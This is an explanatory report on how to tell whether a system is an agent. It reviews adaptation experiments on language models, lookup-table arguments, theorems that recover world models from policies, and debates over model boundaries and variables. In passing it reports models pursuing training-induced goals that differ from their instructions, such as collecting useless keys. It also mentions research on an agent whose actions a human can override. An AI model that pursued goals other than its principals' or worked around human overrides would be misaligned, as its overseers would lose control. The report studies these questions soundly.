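| System | Adapts by itself now | Its creation process would have adapted | Its own learning put the control in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in the pipe | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Spinal reflex | No | Yes, over generations | No |
| Frozen game policy without a memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse that learns where the cheese is | Yes | Yes | Yes |

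The frozen policy meets Dretske's condition if we count training as the program's own learning, but it still walks away from the coin. A program that learned to label photographs from examples would also meet the condition, even if its labels never affected what it saw next. An animal that could foresee the results of its actions from birth, and changed course whenever those results changed, would have no reasons of its own until it had learned something, which is hard to accept. Dretske's condition is more useful for explaining where a rule came from than for predicting what a system will do when its actions have new effects.

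### Language models during a task

Language models combine a frozen policy with an unusually large memory. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, and these normally stay fixed during use. But each output also depends on the whole conversation so far, including instructions, error messages and the results of earlier actions. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of learning in changing conditions, a model with frozen weights adapts through its prompt, its transcript and any stored notes. Notes can also mislead the model, because a confident summary remains just as convincing after conditions change and make it wrong.

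According to the survey, researchers should show that behaviour changes after the environment does, while the weights stay fixed. They should also compare different kinds of memory and look for failures caused by outdated information. Without these tests, they can't rule out that the system succeeded by following instructions or recalling a nearly identical task.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this sort in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They gave models computer tasks to complete by typing commands, then changed the environment without telling them, while keeping the instructions and the standard for success the same. In one example, a model that had always saved its work in a certain folder could no longer write there, but could still succeed by restoring write access. Singh and colleagues kept a change only if the original solution then failed and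 a revised one worked.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 140 pairs of tasks, with five attempts at each version.

| Model | Original environment | Changed environment | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
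| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 |

These results concern the finished system, meaning the model with its fixed weights, its transcript and its tools. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the original environments but did much worse in the changed ones, so success in the original environments was a poor guide to adaptation. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because Singh and colleagues built the changes around its solutions and kept only tasks it had solved at least once.

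Part of the drop occurred because the models had not been told about the change. When Singh and colleagues described it in the instructions, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average. But models often failed to adapt even when they noticed the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80 per cent of runs, according to another model that read the transcripts. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of runs, and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had failed.

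Singh and colleagues also changed how the policy was made. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised its success in altered environments only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent. When half of the training tasks had altered environments, success rose to between 27.6 and 29.5 per cent. The weights were again frozen during the tests, so the resulting policy adapted better without further training.

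*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) also compares training methods. Each model requested the distance between two places from a tool and received an error message stating that the tool now required mode 3 instead of mode 2. The model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the request with mode 3, while the one trained to copy recorded examples continued without acting on the message. These are only sample runs, and the successful model needed only to follow the instruction in the message.

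Tests that give no such hint have produced weaker adaptation. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model trained on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. These chances swapped after 50 choices. Over the next 50, staying with the option that had been better would earn about 10 rewards, while switching at once would earn about 40. Across 32 runs, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better option on average, and in some runs it did not shift at all. This is evidence about how the finished model behaves, but not necessarily about whether it pursues reward, because it was trained to imitate people.

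In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the rule for sorting cards changes without warning, and the player must work out the new one from feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models erred more often by sticking with an old rule than in other ways. This is weak evidence of rigidity, because even a perfect player has to make a mistake before discovering that the rule has changed.

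### Changing the goal

An experimenter can also keep the environment the same and change which outcome counts as success. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped five models partway through household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could then either act or ask what the user wanted. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3 per cent of its responses in the household tasks, 36.7 per cent in the science tasks and 94.6 per cent in the shopping tasks. In the household tasks, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, but 28.9 per cent when it still had a choice to make.

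Carrying on can be reasonable, since a person who found a half-finished job might also guess its purpose. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with a new task for which the recorded action was wrong, such as buying a red product when the recorded action had chosen a blue one. They fine-tuned seven models on recorded examples, and in most settings the models repeated the old action more often as training went on. One model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

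Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to predict a recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence, and that training rewards both equally. The finished model fails to respond to a new goal, much like an overtrained rat acting from habit, but the likely cause of its failure is the process that created it. When they added a penalty to keep the models' predictions sensitive to the task, Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent.

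Arghal and colleagues found more sensitivity to the goal in their grid experiments. The model's performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and goal squares, so it is unlikely to have been following a memorised route. But the model could see the whole of each new grid, and each move still had its usual effect, so the experiment tested how it responded to its input rather than whether it could adapt to new consequences. The researchers suspect that the model was drawn to useless keys because of its training, since keys often bring progress in games. If so, the prompt gave the model one goal while the process that created it had given it a tendency to pursue something else.

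Everitt and colleagues used gentler changes. In one of their block-stacking tasks, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and 20 per cent of the updates contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all the ability they had shown in separate tests. In another task, a tower of up to 15 blocks fell partway through. Models that had scored as more goal-directed elsewhere generally rebuilt more of it, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. These changes are disturbances, like pushing a torpedo off course, and a fixed rule could correct for them.

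Everitt and colleagues came closer to changing the outcome's value when they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The model then built lower towers, and it built higher ones when encouraged to "really go for it". The finished model therefore responded to what it was told about the value of success, but it could also have been matching the tone of the instruction, since neither prompt changed the consequences of building a good tower.

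*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more careful design. Seven models wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts from pairs of prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as which group's lives would be saved. Judges who did not know the consequences compared the two texts. If a model writes to bring about the outcome, it should write better for the outcome it prefers. The paper reports a gap between preferences and behaviour, which suggests that a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to what motivates its work.

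The closest equivalent to the rat experiments would first let an agent learn which action produces which outcome. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes doing this with language models, then devaluing the outcome in one of two ways. The experimenter could tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, or silently set its reward to zero in a separate phase. The silent version is closer to making a rat ill after it eats, because the agent would have to combine two things it had learned separately. But a language model might give the expected response by extrapolating from text, and a task this simple has many possible solutions, so the paper concludes that the agent's behaviour alone "constrains little".

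## Lookup tables and what behaviour reveals about inner structure

A system can adapt to a change only if it receives some evidence of the change as input, and a machine could store the right response to every input in advance. Suppose an engineer gives the vending machine a list that pairs each possible sales history with the price the firm would charge next. When customers become more sensitive to price and sales fall, the machine looks up the new history and charges 3.5. Hiding the sales figures would not distinguish the machine from the firm, because neither can adapt without them.

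This machine is a *lookup table*. It stores the output for every possible history and does not calculate consequences. It would pass every adaptation test that the firm passes.

Inferring structure from behaviour is difficult because many mechanisms can produce the same mapping. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of sorting programs, which put any list into the same order by quite different steps. Every function that a computer can calculate has infinitely many programs that calculate it.

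### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block made this argument about intelligence in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types.

In a test that lasts an hour, two parties can type only a finite number of different conversations. Block imagined programmers who list them all, keep those in which the second party's replies make sense, and store them in a machine. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded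 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The pricing table works the same way. Someone compared the consequences of different prices before the machine left the factory, and the machine only retrieves the results.

### How large the table would be

A complete table is possible only for very small tasks. If a system receives 10 bits of observation at each step, there are 1,024 possible observations per step, about a million possible histories after two steps, and 2^200, or roughly 1.6 × 10^60, after 20. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so a table that used one atom for each history would need more than ten billion Earths. A conversation would need an even larger table. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so twenty remarks of 50 letters each could form about 10^301 different histories.

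Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he replied that it only had to be logically possible because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This reply is fair, and it also applies to any definition that equates being an agent with adapting. But an experimenter wants to know how a real system works, and real systems have limited memory. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test on these grounds in 2007. He argued that if no machine can store more than the observable universe could hold, a fairly short conversation is enough to rule out stored answers.

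This reply works only if the system's maker cannot predict the tests. A list of four prices would have passed every test of changed demand in this report's first table. If the experimenter instead picks conditions at random, a machine that has correct entries for half of them and fails on the rest has about one chance in a million of passing 20 tests.

Even then, the experimenter has ruled out only a lookup table. The short formula for the firm's best price takes up almost no memory. A machine that used it would pass any number of tests with straight-line demand curves without comparing the results of different prices.

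### Who filled in the table

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not think a giant table was a direct counterexample, because the architecture might be in the system itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. Block's machine fits this view because its programmers are part of its causal history.

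The third possibility is luck. A simple program could print every possible pricing table, including a perfect one, but nobody could identify the perfect one without working out the best prices. Luck is not a realistic explanation for a perfect table that someone finds without searching through the alternatives. If each row has two possible actions and only one is right, a random table of just 200 rows has one chance in 1.6 × 10^60 of being right in every row.

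How informative Garrabrant's claim is depends on what counts as an agent-like architecture. If natural selection counts, almost anything that suits its surroundings has such an architecture in its past, but if only deliberate planning counts, a well-adapted reflex is a counterexample. The claim also does little to help predict what the table will do next. If the programmers left out a row and are no longer there to add it, their intelligence will not help the machine when it needs that row.

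### Short programs that do well everywhere

A narrower version of the question leaves out history. *Agent-Structure Problem*, on the forum LessWrong, defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure, usually including some kind of search, that makes them agents. Altair and colleagues (2024) tried to state this mathematically in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Their working idea is that an agent has a model of the world, a way of using it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of what it values.

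They start with a large collection of programs and a varied collection of environments. At each step, a program receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the environment then changes and supplies the next observation. They imagine running every program in every environment and discarding the programs that do badly.

Some of the remaining programs might be tables, so Altair and colleagues also set a maximum length. If each observation is 10 bits, each extra step multiplies the rows in a table by 1,024, while a program that plans can stay the same length. A maximum that is too low would also exclude the agents.

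They hope to show that the remaining programs become more agent-like as the runs get longer, the required performance gets closer to ideal, and the maximum program length gets shorter. Ideally, someone who knew a trained model's size, running time and performance could then calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have.

Nobody has proved this. Altair and colleagues write that they do not yet have even a conjecture, because they have not defined how to measure agent structure. A measure that scored every program zero would make the result true but useless. Altair and colleagues would be equally interested in a proof that some program does well everywhere without agent structure.

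What behaviour reveals about inner structure depends largely on the choice of environments. Altair and colleagues point out that a program can solve every maze without loops by keeping to the left-hand wall, a short rule that involves no map or planning. The pricing formula is a similar rule for straight-line demand. To exclude such rules, the environments have to vary in ways that no simple rule can handle, and nobody has yet said exactly how much variety that takes.

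### Why adapting to many changes takes a causal model

Researchers have made more progress on one part of this structure, the model of the world. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves less than this, because under its definition a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state is a model, even if the action is always the same, as it is for a dial jammed at 6.

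Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a stronger result. They measure performance by *regret*, the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, they show, anyone who knows its policy under each change can work out an approximate causal model of that environment. The main assumptions are these:

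- The agent makes one decision, and the decision does not affect anything else on which its utility depends.
- At least one change to the environment would alter the best decision.
- The agent does well under every *local* change, which sets or shifts a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such changes.
- The investigator knows the agent's utility function.

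The theorem also has exceptions for environments whose numbers happen to cancel out exactly, but these are vanishingly rare.

The firm example shows why mixtures matter. The firm charges 6 whether demand is 100 − 10p or 200 − 20p, so an observer cannot tell from its ordinary price how many customers it has. Suppose we tell the firm that tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be 100 − 8p or the usual demand, and it has to set one price for both cases. The best price is about 6.56 if usual demand is 100 − 10p, but about 6.36 if it is 200 − 20p. An observer who knows the firm's costs and sees it charge 6.56 can infer that it has the smaller number of customers. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same idea. They vary the mixture until the best decision switches, and calculate the unknown probabilities from the point where it does.

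The model has to be causal because correlations can break. The reading on a thermometer outside a shop rises on days when people want cold drinks. If the weather gets hotter, the shop will charge more, but if the shop knows that someone is holding a match to the thermometer, it will leave its price alone. It can get both cases right only by distinguishing the weather from the thermometer reading.

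The reconstruction is exact when there is no regret, but even a little regret introduces errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to it, and the investigator may miss some weak causal links.

The experimenter tells the agent which change has occurred, so this information is an input, as the lookup-table objection says. Richens and Everitt argue that being told is easier than having to discover the change, so an agent that had to discover it would need at least the same knowledge. The theorem allows for this input, and a lookup table that met the theorem's conditions would also contain the information in a causal model.

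The first assumption limits which systems the theorem covers. It can cover the firm if we calculate profit directly from price, demand and cost, but not the mouse on ice, whose choice changes its position and so affects whether it gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of such decisions in 2025.

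### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The chances of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent never acts at random. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

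Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an investigator can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot is on the middle of three icy squares. When it tries to go right, it reaches the right-hand square with probability 0.75, and it can always return to the middle. We tell it to make 20 attempts and give it two ways to succeed. It can beep first and then reach the right-hand square at most k times, or flash a light first and then reach it more than k times. The robot cannot control the ice, so its first action shows only which result it treats as more likely.

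We raise k from 0 one step at a time. When k is 14, flashing gives a 62 per cent chance of success, so a perfect robot flashes. When k is 15, beeping gives a 59 per cent chance, so it beeps. The estimate is the switching point minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, or 14.5/20 = 0.725. With 200 attempts, the robot switches at 150 and the estimate is 0.7475. The estimate is less precise for a less reliable robot. With a failure rate of 0.4 and 20 attempts, the robot might switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate could range from 0.675 to 0.775.

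Because each attempt involves two subgoals and the signal adds one more, 200 attempts have a depth of 401. At that depth, the formula limits the error in the inferred probability to 0.032 for a robot with a failure rate of 0.1. Even for a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.097.

None of this works for goals the agent must achieve on its next step. To reach the right-hand square in one move, the robot only has to know that going right is better than going left, and it would make the same choice whether the move worked 60 per cent of the time or 99. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at such goals, but only at these, its policy puts no limit on the probabilities.

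They tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
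| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the method still worked well when the agents did well on average. Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' mistaken beliefs, which more questioning would not correct.

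The experiment is weaker evidence about whether capable agents must have models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. It shows that the method can recover an existing model from the agent's choices alone, but not what the method would find in a system not designed to have one.

### What later theorems add

Three papers from 2026 relax or question the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because a robot that tossed a coin to decide between beeping and flashing would always do at least half as well as the best robot, even with no information about the ice.

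Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We could ask the robot either to reach the right-hand square r times in a row or to miss it once. With a true probability of 0.75, four successes in a row have a 32 per cent chance, one miss has a 25 per cent chance, and five successes in a row have a 24 per cent chance. A perfect robot therefore prefers four successes to one miss, but one miss to five successes. From those two choices alone, we can infer that the probability is between 0.724 and 0.755.

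Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. He explains that the agent has unlimited time, so after placing its bet it can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, though it may never know that it has succeeded. The only skill it needs is to judge which bet is better, so the "world model" in the theorem can be little more than a set of correct betting odds. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities.

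Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents do well on average and proves that they also need memory. Suppose a mouse has had one of two equally common histories, and its surroundings now look the same after either. After one history, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and after the other, with probability 0.1. A mouse that does not remember its history will find the cheese half the time, however it chooses. A mouse that remembers can go to the likelier side and find it 90 per cent of the time. Good results on such tasks therefore rule out systems that treat the two histories alike, but not a lookup table with a separate row for each history.

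Nayebi also sets a limit on what anyone can recover from an agent's choices. An observer can learn how often going right works, but generally not whether a robot that slipped while going right would also have slipped on that attempt if it had gone left. He adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet the original assumption for very deep goals. They prove that for an imperfect agent whose choice depends only on its goal and present state, no limit below 1 on the failure rate can hold at every depth, because small losses add up. A robot that lost 1 per cent of its remaining chance of success at each subgoal would have lost 63 per cent of its original chance after 100 subgoals.

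They therefore check one action and outcome at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend on a particular probability, its choices must reveal that probability accurately. In their experiment, checking this way lowered the guaranteed limit on the error at depth 100 from about 5.3 per cent to 0.67 per cent. They then had agents find their way through a maze of 625 squares. The agents took nearly the best route when the key and door were in places that had passed the check, but often went round in circles when they had to find a pen and paper in places that had failed it.

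To run the check, the investigator must already have a good estimate of the true probability, perhaps from a simulator. Lu and colleagues show why choices alone are not enough. If an agent does badly, someone can invent a false environment in which the same choices would have been good. For example, an observer could explain the jammed vending machine by saying that it feared a boycott. The theorems rule out such explanations because success is measured in the real environment, so they apply only to agents already known to succeed there.

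### Whether a table has a model

A table can meet the conditions of these theorems, and it doesn't always have to be enormous. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities, and the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only one series of bets for each. With 100 bets in a series, a table would have to store 200,000 one-bit choices, or 25 kilobytes, plus 400 entries for the best move from each state towards each destination. The table would fit in a cheap calculator, and an investigator could recover every probability from it.

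Whether the table then has a world model depends partly on how the term is defined, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous". Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate approximation of the probabilities as a world model. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes such a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. By their definition the table has a world model, and this is a real finding, because nobody could have filled in the table so well without information about the environment.

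But containing information is different from using a model, and we can test for the difference by changing something inside the system. Suppose a planning robot stores the number 0.75 for the ice. If an engineer changes this to 0.25, all the robot's bets about the ice change together, and so do its routes. No single entry in the lookup table represents the ice, so the engineer can change one answer and leave the other 99 in the series as they were, even if they now contradict it.

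Researchers have done something like this with a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt describe how the researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for some positions that could not have come up in training. This is better evidence than any list of correct moves that the network uses a model of the board, but the researchers had to examine and change the network's internals to get it.

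The table is best described as containing the information in a model but having no model that it uses to produce its answers. A real system could not store a separate answer for every case in a large range of goals and conditions, so it would have to derive many answers from something shorter. Good performance across such a range is therefore evidence of a compact internal structure, though the theorems do not establish what form that structure takes.

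### Whether a model makes an agent

Having a world model is not enough to make a system an agent. A weather simulator can predict storms accurately without trying to cause or prevent them. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to avoid the dangers of agents by building AI systems that are essentially world models and only answer questions. These proposals would make no sense if every system with a world model were an agent.

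The theorems concern systems that act, but the investigator supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older problems. Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model. Their method works out a model from a policy and a goal, so the investigator has to know the goal beforehand. The robot that beeps or flashes on request shows that it can serve many different goals, but not that it would pursue any of them if nobody asked.

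An agent also doesn't need a very accurate model. The mouse on ice goes right because it is more likely to find the cheese that way. It would make the same choice if it thought the ice let it go where it wanted 60 per cent of the time instead of 75, and the cheese was on the right 70 per cent of the time instead of 90. It would still switch sides if it learned that the cheese had moved. An investigator could learn almost nothing about these probabilities from the mouse's choices, but the mouse would still pass the adaptation test.

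## How the verdict depends on boundaries and chosen variables

Anyone testing the mouse on ice must first decide where the mouse ends and its environment begins, and which variables to record. Kenton and colleagues recorded only the mouse's choice, its position and whether it got the cheese. Different variables might have led to a different verdict. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) tried to remove part of this dependence by requiring an agent to draw its own boundary.

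### Systems that draw their own boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, a condition they call *individuality*. Observers can group things however they like. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" because the grouping is useful to someone, although nothing about the objects holds them together. If observers also drew the boundaries of agents, each observer would need another observer to draw its boundary, and the explanation would never end.

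They add two others. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. *Normativity* means it regulates its activity by norms that arise from its own organisation, and can succeed or fail by them. A planet has no such norms, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
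| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium counts as an agent. These verdicts concern single interactions, so the kitten could still be an agent when it crawls towards its mother.

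Asymmetry proved the hardest condition to state. Supplying the energy for an action doesn't reliably identify its source, because a gliding bird takes most of its energy from the wind, the problem the soaring hawk posed for Rosenblueth and colleagues. Statistics don't help much either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move almost identically after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker requirement, that the system must sometimes change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as the diver does by jumping and the bird by adjusting its wings.

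Their full definition starts from a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the reactions need. This network is the individual, and its norms are the conditions it needs to keep going. It is an agent if it adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help sustain some of its own processes.

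The rock in the pipe fails because it has no such network. A thermostat also fails, because its parts don't maintain one another and its 20-degree target comes from its owner. Living things that have to regulate their surroundings pass, and the definition also allows non-living agents, such as self-sustaining networks of habits.

The definition also excludes some systems that pass an adaptation test. Suppose a robot searches for cheese and changes direction whenever the cheese moves, but its parts would last just as long if it never found any. The robot's policy depends on the effects of its actions, but the definition excludes it because its survival doesn't depend on them. The definition is therefore better for judging whether an outcome matters to a system's survival than whether the system acts because of that outcome. Distinguishing the plumber's valve from the rock requires evidence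 about why the system acts.

### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues start from this definition but treat adaptivity as a separate, fourth condition. They argue that applying each condition requires first making a choice that the system's behaviour does not settle. They call these four choices together a *reference frame*.

One choice is where to draw the boundary around the system. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, an observer might count a person's stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if a learning program contains a random number generator and a neural network with many layers, an observer could draw the boundary around all of this or around only the last few layers.

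The program's policy is random if the boundary includes its random number generator, but may be deterministic if the generator is outside and its numbers are treated as inputs. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy can be the unique best one for some goal only if it is deterministic, so the same program can meet or fail that condition depending on where the observer places the boundary.

The observer also has to decide what counts as the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe falling over as the wall's action, but the ball and its operator caused it. A bird that flaps its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. Telling these cases apart requires a causal model, and Abel and colleagues point out that the answer then depends on which variables the model includes.

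An observer must also choose which goals count as meaningful, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Choosing among goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.

The last choice is what counts as adapting, since the same policy can be adaptive or fixed depending on whether a change of output is enough. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's *On the definition of adaptivity* (1963), which held that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. If adapting means continuing to earn the highest possible profit, the stuck vending machine adapts to a doubling of its customers, because the best price stays at 6, but not to a change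 in their sensitivity to price.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument shows that the usual definitions leave these choices open. Although they repeatedly call the choices arbitrary, they do not show that every choice is equally good.

Their discussion of boundaries also doesn't address the main claim of Barandiaran and colleagues, who accept that observers can draw a boundary anywhere but argue that one boundary is special because the processes inside it sustain one another. Whether they do is a fact about the system, and an experimenter could check it by stopping one process and seeing which others fail.

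An experimenter still has to decide how long to wait before concluding that an isolated process is running down. Barandiaran and colleagues also accept that one organism may contain several self-sustaining networks, including its metabolism, its immune system and patterns of activity in its brain, and that these networks can overlap. Their criterion reduces the number of reasonable boundaries but may leave more than one.

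### Leaving out a variable

The causal procedure's labels depend predictably on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues explain that if the model leaves out an agent's true utility, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead, and if the model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the effects of that decision as decisions.

Suppose an experimenter doesn't know about the cheese and records only the mouse's choice and its position. The cheese is mostly on the right, so the mouse chooses right when the ice usually carries it the way it chose, and left when the ice usually carries it the opposite way. In both cases it ends up on the right-hand square 75 per cent of the time. Nothing in the model comes after the mouse's position, so the procedure labels position as the utility, and the mouse seems to want to be on the right.

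Another experimenter records the mouse's position and the cheese's location but not the mouse's choice. When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse's chance of being on the right falls from 75 to 25 per cent. The procedure now labels position as a decision, although the mouse slips a quarter of the time and so does not fully control where it ends up.

Kenton and colleagues give an example with three modellers and a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect.

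| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the full model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. In a model without the blueprint, a change of scale leads to a different thermometer. These results don't conflict, because the two models define the thermometer's mechanism differently. In the full model, it is the rule by which the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, while in the model without the blueprint, it is which thermometer the workshop produces, and that depends on the designer.

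All three descriptions are reasonable in their own context. Someone did decide to make that kind of thermometer, and the designer did want the workshop to produce it. But a reader who saw the model without the blueprint might conclude that the thermometer itself makes decisions. The label "decision" shows that something upstream adapts to the outcome, which could be the labelled object or a person the modeller left out.

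### Disputes over the mechanism variables

The modeller has to choose the variables and also specify which of them are mechanisms. In his critique of the paper, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it directly and it can be observed only through an object-level variable. He also thought that some of the arrows in the mouse's diagram pointed the wrong way. He read the mechanisms in that diagram as beliefs in the mouse's brain, so he thought the arrows should run from what the mouse observes to what it believes.

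The objection that such interventions are only imagined does not apply to the ice, because an experimenter can make a floor less slippery by putting sand on it. The objection is more serious for a variable like a person's underlying preferences, which nobody can simply set to a new value. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since they advise modellers to use a variable, including one for a mechanism, only if it is clear how to measure and intervene on it. Their arrows and Leventov's can both be right, because the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's estimate of it are different variables.

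Ryan Carey accepted that the definition works once someone has divided the variables, but doubted that a physical system comes with such a division. He added that an action's effects can influence the action only through something that represents them in advance, because an action cannot influence itself retroactively. The paper does not specify which of a policy's causes count as such representations.

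The division can confuse even specialists. Kenton and colleagues describe an earlier paper by Langlois and Everitt about an agent whose actions a human can override. The paper's diagram showed the agent's policy as if it were an ordinary variable, with an arrow leading to it from the override. Readers could think the agent sees the override before it acts, although in fact it has only learned over time how overrides tend to work.

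Tom Everitt's reply to Carey, that repeated trials give a natural division, is also relevant to the arrows Leventov asked for. In the slot machine example, the diagram for two rounds contains those arrows, and they disappear only when Kenton and colleagues merge the two rounds into one. Observing the merged policy means observing the second-round policy, while intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds. The mechanisms therefore summarize a longer process that an experimenter could record in full. This also partly answers Carey's question about representations, since the test depends only on whether the policy changes, not on what inside the program changes it.

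Someone still has to decide what counts as one round. Suppose the cheese stays on one side for 100 trials and then moves to a side picked at random for the next 100. If a round is one trial, the placing of the cheese is a mechanism, and a mouse that switches sides has changed its policy. If a round is a block of 100 trials, the side is just a variable that can differ between rounds, and the mouse may follow the same policy in every block, trying both sides and then staying with the better one.

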